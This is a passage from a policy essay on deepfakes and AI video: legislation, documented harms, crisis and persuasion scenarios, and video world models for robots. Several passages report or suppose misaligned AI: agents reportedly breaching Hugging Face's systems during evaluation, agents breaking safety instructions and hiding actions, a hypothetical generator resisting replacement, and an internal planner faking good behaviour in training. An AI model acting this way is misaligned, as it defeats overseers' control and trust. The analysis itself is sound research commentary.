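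The states whose legislatures have passed frontier-model bills have also been active on deepfakes. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require frontier developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents. By July 2026, Illinois legislators had passed a similar bill that adds yearly outside audits. In CAID's count of deepfake bills since 2019, New York ranks first with 49, California second with 36 and Illinois fifth with 21. This overlap could mean that interest in one AI problem leads to interest in others, perhaps because legislators and their staff learn about the subject while drafting an easy bill. Another possible explanation is that large, Democratic-led states with plenty of staff write more technology bills of every kind.

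In 2026, state legislators' interest shifted away from deepfakes. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July and reports that companion chatbots had become the most active area, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. If deepfakes had kept frontier bills off the agenda, those bills should have advanced after this shift. But only a handful of states introduced them, and Connecticut passed only a narrow provision protecting whistleblowers at frontier companies.

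Federal opposition is a more likely obstacle. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws, but said that the federal government should leave rules on child safety alone. Babwah Brennen notes that this may have encouraged states to legislate on subjects such as chatbots. A legislator who expects the federal government to sue over a frontier AI law has a good reason to drop it, even if there is enough time to pass it.

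### Did Europe trade safety rules for a deepfake ban?

A law the European Union passed in 2026 looks more like a direct exchange. The duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May, negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the package postpones the duties to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as policing, hiring and education, and to August 2028 for safety components in products. It also bans "nudifiers", AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the ban.

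The timing makes it less likely that politicians gave industry its delay in exchange for a popular ban on nudification apps. The European Commission had proposed the package in November 2025 to simplify the rules, and the official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* describes the ban as an addition to a package meant to soften the AI Act. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* traces the ban to the scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The delay would probably have gone ahead without that scandal.

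The negotiators may still have made a smaller trade. Agreement took three rounds, the last nine hours long. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the nudifier ban a key part of its mandate, and members who disliked the delay may have found it easier to accept once they had the ban. But the other lead negotiator, Arba Kokalari, praised the delay as good for European start-ups, so at least part of the Parliament already supported it. Establishing a trade would require comparing successive drafts to see whether the Parliament made concessions on the dates as it won them on the ban.

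The negotiators were stricter about synthetic media than about most other things in the package. They delayed the duty to watermark AI-generated content too, but only until December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

Even if a trade were proven, it would have done little harm to alignment. The postponed duties cover biometrics, schools, jobs, policing, borders and critical infrastructure. Apart from critical infrastructure, these are mainly areas where AI already treats people unfairly, so the delay would hurt job applicants and migrants more than people worried about extinction. The critics of 2023 feared that concern about extinction would distract governments from such harms. In this case, the EU banned one present harm and postponed rules on several others.

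### Artists as allies

Deepfakes and image generators have also created opponents of AI companies who might be useful to people who want AI to slow down. In December 2022, artists staged a mass protest against AI images on the portfolio site ArtStation, and some reportedly began raising money to hire a lobbyist for stricter copyright law. They had an immediate grievance and an audience, which campaigns about extinction often lack.

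Supporters of an alliance with artists argue that anger about AI will grow anyway as more people lose work to it, and that angry people will push for a bad policy if nobody offers them a good one. One climate organiser suggested explaining to artists' groups how a sound proposal for governing AI would help them, then working with those that agree. The campaign would gain support even if half of the groups refused.

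The main objection, first made that same month, is that AI development depends on data, chips and better algorithms, and a rule meant to slow it by restricting one leaves the others free. Copyright law restricts data, and if it went so far that companies could train only on out-of-copyright works, their models would learn mostly from books and pictures about a century old. It isn't obvious that such models would be easier to align. Alignment researchers might also lose access to data they need. Bad rules are hard to repeal once an industry has adapted to them, and if the restriction ended, AI could advance suddenly as companies caught up.

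A copyright rule that covered only images would make image generators more expensive but hardly affect coding agents. If companies responded as OpenAI did when it closed Sora, the artists' victory would speed up development of the systems that alignment researchers fear most. A rule that also covered text and code would at least raise the cost of training frontier models.

People angry about data centres may be better allies on this point. Dozens of American cities have paused data-centre construction, and by July 2026 states had passed 28 data-centre laws that year, many of them giving states more control over construction or protecting households from higher electricity bills. Although hardly any of these measures have to do with extinction, limits on new data centres directly affect frontier models, which need enormous amounts of computing power. However, the limits would also make chips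 scarcer for alignment research, and companies could build elsewhere.

Alliances also have drawbacks. Some people who worry about extinction believe that association with campaigns about bias has turned the Trump administration and many in Congress against the word "safety", so that officials who might have listened to a warning about extinction stop listening when they hear it. Allying with artists could cause a different problem, because a campaign that people see as protecting illustrators' incomes could find it harder to persuade a senator that everyone's life is at stake. It is also arguably dishonest for a campaign to demand stricter copyright when its real aim is to slow the race to build powerful AI.

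The 2022 objection included an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away. In that case, there would be little time to wait for better-designed rules, and joining forces with vaguely friendly groups would be desperate but sensible. By the same reasoning, people who now expect such systems within five years should be less choosy about their allies than they were in 2022, though they would still have to check that a proposed rule slows frontier models and not just image and video generation.

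## Direct risk: could synthetic images and video cause a catastrophe?

Deepfakes get so much political attention because they already hurt people. But even common and severe harms can fall far short of a catastrophe, which means mass death or the breakdown of major institutions. To cause a catastrophe, a fake would have to set off a chain of events, such as a war.

### Harm that people already suffer

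Much of the documented harm is sexual. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent of whom said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country with 50 million adults would have 1.1 million victims. School pupils have used "nudify" apps to make and share fake nude pictures of their classmates, mostly girls, and some people use sexual deepfakes to abuse a partner. Bengio and colleagues also repeat a popular estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic, but this figure is probably out of date. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to a 2019 report, published before the public had today's generators.

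The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The videos often include real, recognisable victims, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). Jacques's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of the AI-generated videos belonged to the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of videos made without AI.

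The overall total grew much less than the number of videos. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives 8,029 AI images and videos for 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, which implies that still images fell by about a third while videos rose sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that still images have since risen again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 from 4,512 in the whole of 2025. These are all counts of what analysts found, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked.

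Fraudsters use cloned voices and faces to pose as executives or relatives, and executives have transferred millions to them. In one study described by Bengio and colleagues, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time, although fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to spot. Reported incidents are rising, but there are no reliable totals, partly because victims are embarrassed to come forward. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) points out that fraud should be one of the easier harms to measure, because people tracked losses from online scams before generative AI existed.

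More people see harmful deepfakes than are victims of them. Sippy and colleagues surveyed 1,403 British adults in June 2024, and about 15 per cent reported seeing harmful deepfakes such as pornography and scams. The survey also asked about six political deepfakes that had circulated and five that the researchers had invented to account for false memories. Only 5.7 per cent recalled the ones that had circulated.

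All this can destroy someone's reputation, savings or health, and legislators have good reason to ban the worst of it. But the harm mostly grows one victim at a time. Twice as many nudify apps may mean twice as many victims, while courts, hospitals and governments continue to function. The institution most likely to be damaged is child protection. Lai and colleagues report fears that a flood of synthetic abuse images would take up the time of investigators trying to find real children. That would be a terrible failure of one service, but well short of a general breakdown.

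### A false video in a military crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are close to war, and a synthetic video appears to show one of them preparing to fire its missiles. To cause a catastrophe, the video has to reach people who can order an attack, pass their checks, and change their decision before anyone shows that it is fake. The decision must then lead to mass death.

Synthetic images can reach decision-makers fairly easily. In *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus, Meier (2025) explains that propagandists used to stage a scene, doctor a photograph or reuse an old one that an opponent might recognise. With a generator, they can describe the picture they need and make thousands of versions. Meier thinks armed forces could release masses of such images to cause surprise, confusion and shock. The volume would help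 the attacker because analysts need time to check each image.

Verification is the step most likely to stop a fake video from leading to a nuclear strike. The United States and Russia watch for missile launches with satellites and radar, so a video of a launch that these systems had not detected would look suspicious. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellites and radar stations, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert within minutes. A clip from social media would start with far less credibility than that alarm, which came through a trusted military system. The protection is weaker between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, which have less warning equipment and could hit each other with missiles within minutes.

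Satellites are also no help when a video shows a massacre in a village or a general giving an order, so people have to correct the record. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. He denied it the same day, and the soldiers fought on. But the fake was crude and the government had warned the public to expect one, so the episode is weak evidence of how people would respond to a good, unexpected forgery.

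A lie can gain credibility if it has time to spread. Meier recounts a Soviet operation that planted a story in an Indian newspaper in 1983, claiming that the American army had created AIDS in a laboratory. Newspapers in other countries repeated it, two East German biologists claimed in 1986 to have proof, and in 1987 it reached American television. By then the story's source was hard to trace. Social media could shorten those four years to hours, but in a nuclear crisis the victims of the lie would be looking for reasons to doubt it.

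A fake video can affect leaders' decisions even if they don't believe it. If a fake video of a massacre enrages the public, a president who knows the truth may still feel pressure to retaliate. The government then has to convince its citizens, as well as its own officials, that the video is fake, and some citizens may suspect a cover-up.

The chance that one forged video turns a crisis into a catastrophe is roughly

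r × v × c × e

where r is the chance that it reaches the decision-makers, v the chance that it then survives verification, c the chance that it changes a decision before a correction arrives, and e the chance that this decision leads to mass death. If r is 50 per cent, v and c are 5 per cent each, and e is 10 per cent, the result is 1 in 8,000. These values are invented, and they matter less than the way they depend on each other. A video might survive verification precisely because communications have failed, and then the correction will be late as well. If c is 50 per cent in those cases, the risk is 1 in 800.

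Generators add only part of that risk. If a mislabelled clip from an earlier war would have worked half as often, generators account for the other half. We can't estimate the numbers from past cases because there is no record of synthetic videos starting wars, but a wargame could help. The organisers would give some teams a forged video and others the same false claim in writing, release a correction after a set time, and count how many teams had already escalated.

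### Persuading a whole population

Mass persuasion would cause a catastrophe more slowly. Someone has to produce persuasive material, get it to enough people, and keep them persuaded until they vote or act. Their votes or actions then have to lead to catastrophe, for example by electing a leader who dismantles the courts or starts a major war.

Video seems better at convincing people that something happened than at changing their opinions. In 2021, the political scientist Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues published two experiments with 7,609 Americans, who saw political messages as videos, as transcripts or not at all. People who watched a video were more likely to believe that the event in it was real, but their opinions and intentions moved only slightly more than those of people who read the transcript. So a forger gains most from video when lying about an event, such as a bribe or an atrocity,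 and little when trying to change people's views on an issue such as taxes.

The largest effects come from written conversation. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 25,982 participants in which short AI-written texts moved opinions on policy by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for texts written by people. In another, with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI moved opinions by about 12 points. The studies differ in other ways too, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

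*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including experts. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included random members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who canvass for charities, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them and then came back. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat on a neutral subject.

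| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The AI won mainly because it wrote much more than the debaters. Its average reply was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

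If the AI persuades people by producing more words than a human can, video removes that advantage. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a presenter would need almost two minutes to read out one of the AI's replies, and a ten-second clip fits only about 25 words. A realistic video caller that argued with voters would have to speak at human speed, and at that speed the AI was only as persuasive as a coached champion. That is still very persuasive, and a campaign could run thousands of such callers at once, but the language model would supply the arguments.

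Most of the persuasive effect faded within months, for both the AI and the human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In a separate test, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers increased it by about 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

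This chain of events would probably fail because a campaign could not reach enough people. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. If a campaign held such conversations with 5 per cent of voters, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points ten months later. A campaign could time its conversations for the last week before a close election, but its rivals could do the same. Bengio and colleagues note that distributing material often costs more than making it, and cite a finding that only about 1 per cent of the posts that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading were AI-generated.

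Persuasion has to reach far fewer people if the target is one official with access to a weapon, or an engineer who can switch off a safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with harmful aims might influence the people who audit them. A deepfake could help by imitating the engineer's boss on a video call, but a long written conversation might do more to persuade the engineer.

### Propaganda for killers

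Extremists also need to persuade only a few people. Graphika's *Close to the Edge* (2026) describes online groups that, between November 2025 and April 2026, celebrated mass murderers with AI video, relying heavily on Sora. Earlier clips showed animated killers dancing beside a count of their victims, but the newer ones were lifelike. They reenacted attacks or showed the killers playing with children and living ordinary lives. Graphika, which investigates online networks, thinks this material makes violence seem normal and may encourage some viewers to attack.

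When OpenAI announced Sora's closure, some users were already making similar clips with Kling, Veo 3 and other tools. Any single generator therefore adds little risk as long as the others allow the same material. Stricter rules across all of them would reduce the risk more, though users have found ways around both the generators' filters and social media moderation.

*Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, finds that generative AI has added little to what terrorists can do. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan used AI-made news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but this did not become routine. Only about 2 per cent of posts by British far-right groups and personalities on X between January and May 2025 contained AI-generated material. Wells also covers three violent incidents in 2025 in which the attackers seem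 to have used AI for planning, writing or building: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland and a bomb on the New York subway tracks. None of the public cases shows AI giving attackers an ability they would have struggled to get elsewhere.

Organised criminals have adopted the same tools much faster than terrorists have, for uses including fraud and sexual images, so poor software and strict filters can't fully explain the terrorists' slow uptake. Wells suggests that terrorists already have methods that work, and that ideology may deter some of them from using the tools. His survey predates the Sora videos, which are evidence that terrorists now use the tools more widely in propaganda, but not that they have become better at carrying out attacks.

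A shooting inspired by a video would be an atrocity, but a catastrophe requires something like an engineered pandemic. Very roughly, the risk of one depends on the number of people willing to cause it multiplied by the share of them who could. If videos made 10 per cent more people willing, the risk would rise by 10 per cent. If another AI system made ten times as many of them able to get a suitable weapon, the risk would rise tenfold. The risk is therefore most likely to grow through people's ability to cause a pandemic, and video generators add almost nothing to that ability.

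### When real footage looks fake

Fakes can also do damage by making people doubt genuine recordings. Suppose that a video shows a minister taking a bribe. Before watching it, a voter thinks there is an even chance that the minister is corrupt. Let a be the chance that such a video would exist if the minister had taken the bribe, and b the chance that it would exist if not. By Bayes' rule,

odds of guilt after watching = odds before × (a ÷ b)

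Suppose a voter thinks a minister is as likely to be guilty of an offence as innocent, then sees an incriminating video. When forging is difficult, the chance of such a video appearing might be 50 per cent if the minister is guilty and only 1 per cent if the minister is innocent, so the voter should end up 98 per cent sure of guilt. When anyone can forge the scene, the second figure might rise to 25 per cent, and the same video should leave the voter only 67 per cent sure. Even a genuine video therefore loses much of its value as evidence. A guilty minister can exploit this by calling the video a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

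Such doubt has already played a part in a political crisis. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had fallen ill and been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address for 2019. He looked strange in it, and some opponents said it was a deepfake, though experts who later examined it found no sign of forgery. A week after the address, soldiers attempted a coup and said the speech had deepened their doubts about his ability to govern. The coup failed within hours. Since his illness and long absence were real, the soldiers might have acted even if deepfakes had never existed.

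Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024. When participants read about a real politician's scandal, a false claim that the story was fake won the politician some support. The claim mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video, and it did not reduce their general trust in the media. But the researchers ran these experiments before convincing video generators were widely available. If they repeated the experiments now and false denials worked against video too, that would be the best sign yet that people no longer treat video as proof.

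There is very little evidence outside such experiments. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 papers and reports on how generative AI might harm public information, and only nine claimed to measure an impact. All nine were single surveys or laboratory experiments on narrow questions, such as whether people could tell AI material from human work. Lai and colleagues suggest using court records instead. Researchers could look at cases that relied on recordings and check whether defendants won more often by claiming fabrication after the new tools appeared. A rise would suggest that real evidence had become easier to dismiss. But some of the claims would be true, so researchers would also need a reliable way to detect fakes.

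Telling real footage from fake remains difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that detection tools do about 50 per cent worse on real-world fakes than on standard tests. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI videos that people identified correctly from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent. Cameras that digitally sign each recording could help prove that footage is genuine, but most existing footage is unsigned, and a witness in a war zone may have only an old phone that can't sign recordings.

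In a survey by Sippy and colleagues, most respondents still trusted pictures, video and sound online, even though over nine in ten worried that deepfakes would increase distrust in information and most weren't confident that they could spot one. Perhaps people worry about the gullibility of others, or perhaps they trust a clip because of who posted it.

The argument is most likely to fail at the step from doubting video to the breakdown of institutions. Courts and elections existed long before cameras, and they relied on witnesses, documents and officials who could be punished for lying. Photographs could mislead too, and Meier shows one from the First World War battle of Passchendaele with a doctored sky. A society that loses confidence in anonymous clips could fall back on sources with a reputation to protect. But this works only if its factions still trust some of the same sources. If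 they don't, a recording may be the only evidence both sides still accept. Lost trust would also make a military crisis more dangerous, because a government can't use genuine footage to correct a false video if nobody believes the genuine footage either.

### Could a generator be dangerous on its own?

So far, a person has always chosen to make or misuse the fake, but an AI agent might cause harm without anyone intending it. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that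 hosts AI models.

An ordinary video generator meets none of these conditions. It turns noise into a clip and stops. It usually keeps no memory between requests, and it can't send the clip anywhere or detect how people reacted. The next user's clip doesn't depend on whether the last user obeyed a hidden suggestion.

Developers could add the missing parts one at a time. If they trained the generator to maximise the time people spend watching, it would have something like a goal, and it might learn to make enraging or addictive clips. It still wouldn't plan, because each clip would be a separate task. If they rewarded it for each viewer's total viewing time over a year, it might learn to make a less exciting clip today to build a habit that leads to more viewing later. If they also gave it an internet connection, a budget and the ability to run code, it could buy advertising, open accounts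 or interfere with attempts to replace it. By then the video generator would be one part of an agent, and the danger would come mostly from the parts that plan and act.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter make the related argument that even a very advanced AI system trained to imitate people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction. A system that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system towards good imitations.

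Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments for the opposite view, by writers including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Most of these describe a process inside the imitator that develops its own aims. For example, the best way to predict people might be to run an internal planner, which could predict well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own aims when it had the chance. Cohen and Hutter consider all these stories implausible and think their supporters have to justify every step. They also point out that Christiano considers his own argument only possibly correct, and that Gwern Branwen, whose scenario is the basis of another argument, doesn't think it likely.

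A critic in the comments on the paper agrees that imitators are likely to be safe, but disagrees with its reasoning. He thinks they are likely to be safe because they won't be powerful enough, which would no longer hold if developers later made them more powerful. He argues that no one has ever been able to control all of humanity, so we can't tell from history what people would do with that power. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted to take 10 trillion dollars without other people's consent, if they could get away with it. Another commenter replies that most people lose interest in extra wealth long before that point, that people gain power gradually, and that many imitators would exist at once and keep each other in check.

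The critic has the stronger argument, because a safe motive and a lack of power are different protections, and only a safe motive would still protect us after a large increase in capability. But the dispute matters less for video generators than for chatbots. A video generator imitates recordings, including those of storms and traffic as well as people. Even a perfect imitation of a clip of a dictator has no effect until somebody acts on it. The hidden planner is still conceivable, but it would have to influence the world through clips that users ask for, without seeing the results.

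This reassurance weakens as developers move away from pure imitation. When they tune a generator to produce what people prefer, they train it to score well. That is a step towards the agents Cohen and Hutter fear, which are trained to be as competent as possible at long-term plans, but the step is small while each score depends on a single clip. A planner connected to a video-based world model may also be dangerous, even though the world model itself only predicts.

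### Deepfakes beside other AI risks

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread adoption of AI. The table gives the category and evidence they report for each risk most relevant here. The last column follows from the evidence above.

| Risk | Category | Evidence by late 2025 | What image and video generation adds |
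|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime | Malicious use | Many documented cases, few reliable totals | A great deal, along with cloned voices |
| Influence and manipulation | Malicious use | Clear effects in experiments, but not yet widespread in practice | False evidence, while text does more of the arguing |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Impersonation to obtain passwords or access |
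| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices | Almost nothing |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Progress in relevant abilities, but not enough to pose the risk yet | Little, unless the generator is part of an agent |

Deepfakes and biological weapons are in the same risk category because people misuse AI to make both, regardless of the scale of the harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk doesn't mean that it is likely or severe. The evidence is strongest for harm from fake media and for AI's ability to find weaknesses in software. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence is mostly laboratory studies, models and theory. Deepfakes would therefore rank near the top by number of known victims, but well below an engineered pandemic by worst plausible outcome.

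Their assessment of loss of control, which used evidence from before December 2025, is the most outdated. They judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. By September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was warning that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. An agent could do all of these things without generating images.

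## Indirect risk: shared methods, copied models and competition

A video generator that can't do much harm by itself may still make other systems more capable, because engineers can reuse its network. The clearest case is robotics, where several teams now build robot controllers from video generators, some starting from models that companies released for making clips.

### How a video generator becomes a world model

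An ordinary video generator predicts how a scene will continue, given some earlier frames and a prompt. A world model also takes account of actions, which *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a paper on testing robots in simulation, calls control signals. In symbols, the video generator estimates

p(next frames | earlier frames, prompt)

while the world model estimates

p(next frames | earlier frames, action)

An agent can use the second kind of prediction to try out actions before taking any. For example, it can feed in "reach left" and "reach right", compare the two predicted clips, and pick the action whose clip ends better.

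Videos labelled with actions are scarce. The internet has plenty of footage of people cooking, but hardly any of it records how each joint moved. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, measured how much labelling a world model needs. They trained a system called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, but supplied the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only some of it. They then scored its predictions on a scale from 0 (a model trained with no actions) to 100 (one trained with all of them). With 100 hours of actions, Dreamer 4 scored 85 on one measure of image accuracy and 100 on another. With ten hours, it scored 53 and 75. It also learned to predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game where it had seen only video without actions. Dreamer 4 therefore learned most of what it knew from unlabelled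 video.

Dreamer 4 then learned to play, first by imitating the human players and then by practising inside its own predicted clips, where a second component estimated how well each attempt had gone. It never played the real game during training. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An experienced human finds a diamond in about 20 minutes. But an agent that Hafner and colleagues built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made the iron pickaxe only 11 per cent of the time.

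*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview whose later edition covers Dreamer 4, compares this recipe to the one for language models, in which developers train a large network on a lot of human data, then improve it by trial and error on its own output. Google DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 from scratch, so it wasn't built from any consumer product. It does share a method with the consumer generators, which also learn to remove noise from compressed video.

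### Robots built on video generators

Ordinary video generation contributes more directly to DreamZero, a robot controller from the chipmaker Nvidia. Ye, Ge and colleagues describe it in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). They started with Wan2.1, an openly released generator that turns a picture into a video, and trained it further on about 500 hours of people remotely operating a two-armed robot in homes, shops and offices. It learned to predict both the next stretch of video and the movements that would produce it. The robot carries out those movements, the controller replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle initially took 5.7 seconds, far too slow for a robot holding a cup. Ye and colleagues cut that to 0.15 seconds, partly by using two chips to compute the estimates with and without the prompt at the same time.

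The main alternative starts from a language model that can read images. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes the trade-off between the two approaches. A controller built on a language model starts with broad knowledge of words and objects, but learns physics only from robot data. Training on video teaches a controller how scenes change, but leaves it less prepared to follow or reason about language. The table compares DreamZero with the best language-based rival in Nvidia's tests.

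| Test | DreamZero | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks in new places, average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks, average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks, average progress | 49% | 33% |
| One-armed robot, unfamiliar tasks, fully completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

The progress score gives partial credit, for example when a robot grasps a shoelace without untying it. The bottom row amounts to nine successes against five in 40 attempts, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Nvidia also ran the tests itself. The results on the two-armed robot are more convincing, because the gaps are wide and the competing models had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data.

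Most of DreamZero's failures began with a bad video prediction, which the robot then carried out. Ye and colleagues infer that a better video generator would directly make a better robot. If so, work on showing hands holding cups correctly in advertising clips may also help robots pick up cups. They also found that adding 12 minutes of video of people doing tasks, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved performance on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42 per cent in relative terms.

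Other robotics researchers are less sure that the skill carries over so easily. *Action Images* (2026) calls the gap between predicting new videos well and acting well in new situations a central bottleneck. The computation required is another obstacle, and teams are finding ways to reduce it. *TAPESTRY* (2026) describes a video network retrained to produce movements directly, because generating a whole clip first is slow and adds errors. *W2A* (2026) uses the video model only as a teacher during training and discards it before the robot is deployed.

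Consumer demand for video probably led to these robots being developed sooner. Few robotics teams could have justified training a 14-billion-parameter video model just to test whether it helped, but companies selling video generation already had a reason to train one. Nobody has estimated how much time this saved. Without that demand, Nvidia might have trained its own model a year or two later, and OpenAI's transfer of the Sora team to robotics suggests that interest in the approach no longer depends on a video app.

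Robots matter to extinction risk because an AI system that got rid of people would currently have no one to run its power stations and chip factories. Capable robots would remove that protection. A robot that completes fewer than a quarter of unfamiliar household tasks is far from able to run a chip factory, so this danger is more distant than that of a language-based agent breaking into computers.

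Video models can also make robots safer. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind trained its generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras would see as it moved. The team ran eight versions of a robot controller in this simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the controllers accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. The team then used an image editor to add hazards to the scenes, found unsafe behaviour in simulation, and reproduced some of it on real robots. Finding such behaviour in simulation first reduces the risk of injury, but a simulator that gets the physics of a knife slightly wrong could make a dangerous robot appear safe. Easier testing also speeds up development. *OSCAR* (2026), which describes a similar simulator trained on a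 single chip, lists faster development as a benefit.

### Can video models reason?

Language models learned to translate, write code and solve mathematics problems largely as a by-product of predicting text. If video models gained general abilities in the same way from predicting frames, there would be less reason to treat them as harmless. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that this has begun. They tested the company's video generator, Veo 3, on tasks it had not been trained for. They gave it a picture and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, and checked whether the resulting video completed the task. They analysed 18,384 videos covering 62 qualitative tasks and seven quantitative ones.

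| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges in a photograph (maximum 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised program |
| Separating objects in a photograph (maximum 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image model Nano Banana |
| Lining up the right number of animals | up to 93% | Veo 2 about as good as guessing |
| Solving a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing analogies that involve reflection or rotation | below 33% | 33% for guessing |

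Google announced Veo 2 and Veo 3 about five months apart, so the improvement on mazes was fast. But all the scores except those for analogies are based on the best of ten attempts. A model with a one-in-seven chance of solving any given maze on each attempt would solve 79 per cent of mazes within ten attempts. Repeated attempts are useful when a program can check the answers, but a robot carrying boiling water has to succeed on its first attempt.

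It is also unclear how much of the reasoning Veo 3 did. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved some of the tasks, including a Sudoku. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably find the answer from the picture alone. When given the mazes as text, Gemini beat Veo 3 on small ones but fell behind on 9×9 ones, so a video model may have an advantage on large spatial problems.

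Later tests have mostly been less favourable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and found it promising over short stretches but weak on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the abilities of six models varied greatly between kinds of problem. *Thinking with Video* (2025) is more optimistic, and reports that video models do better when they see a few worked examples or when researchers take the most common answer from several attempts. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether these models learn any structured picture of the world.

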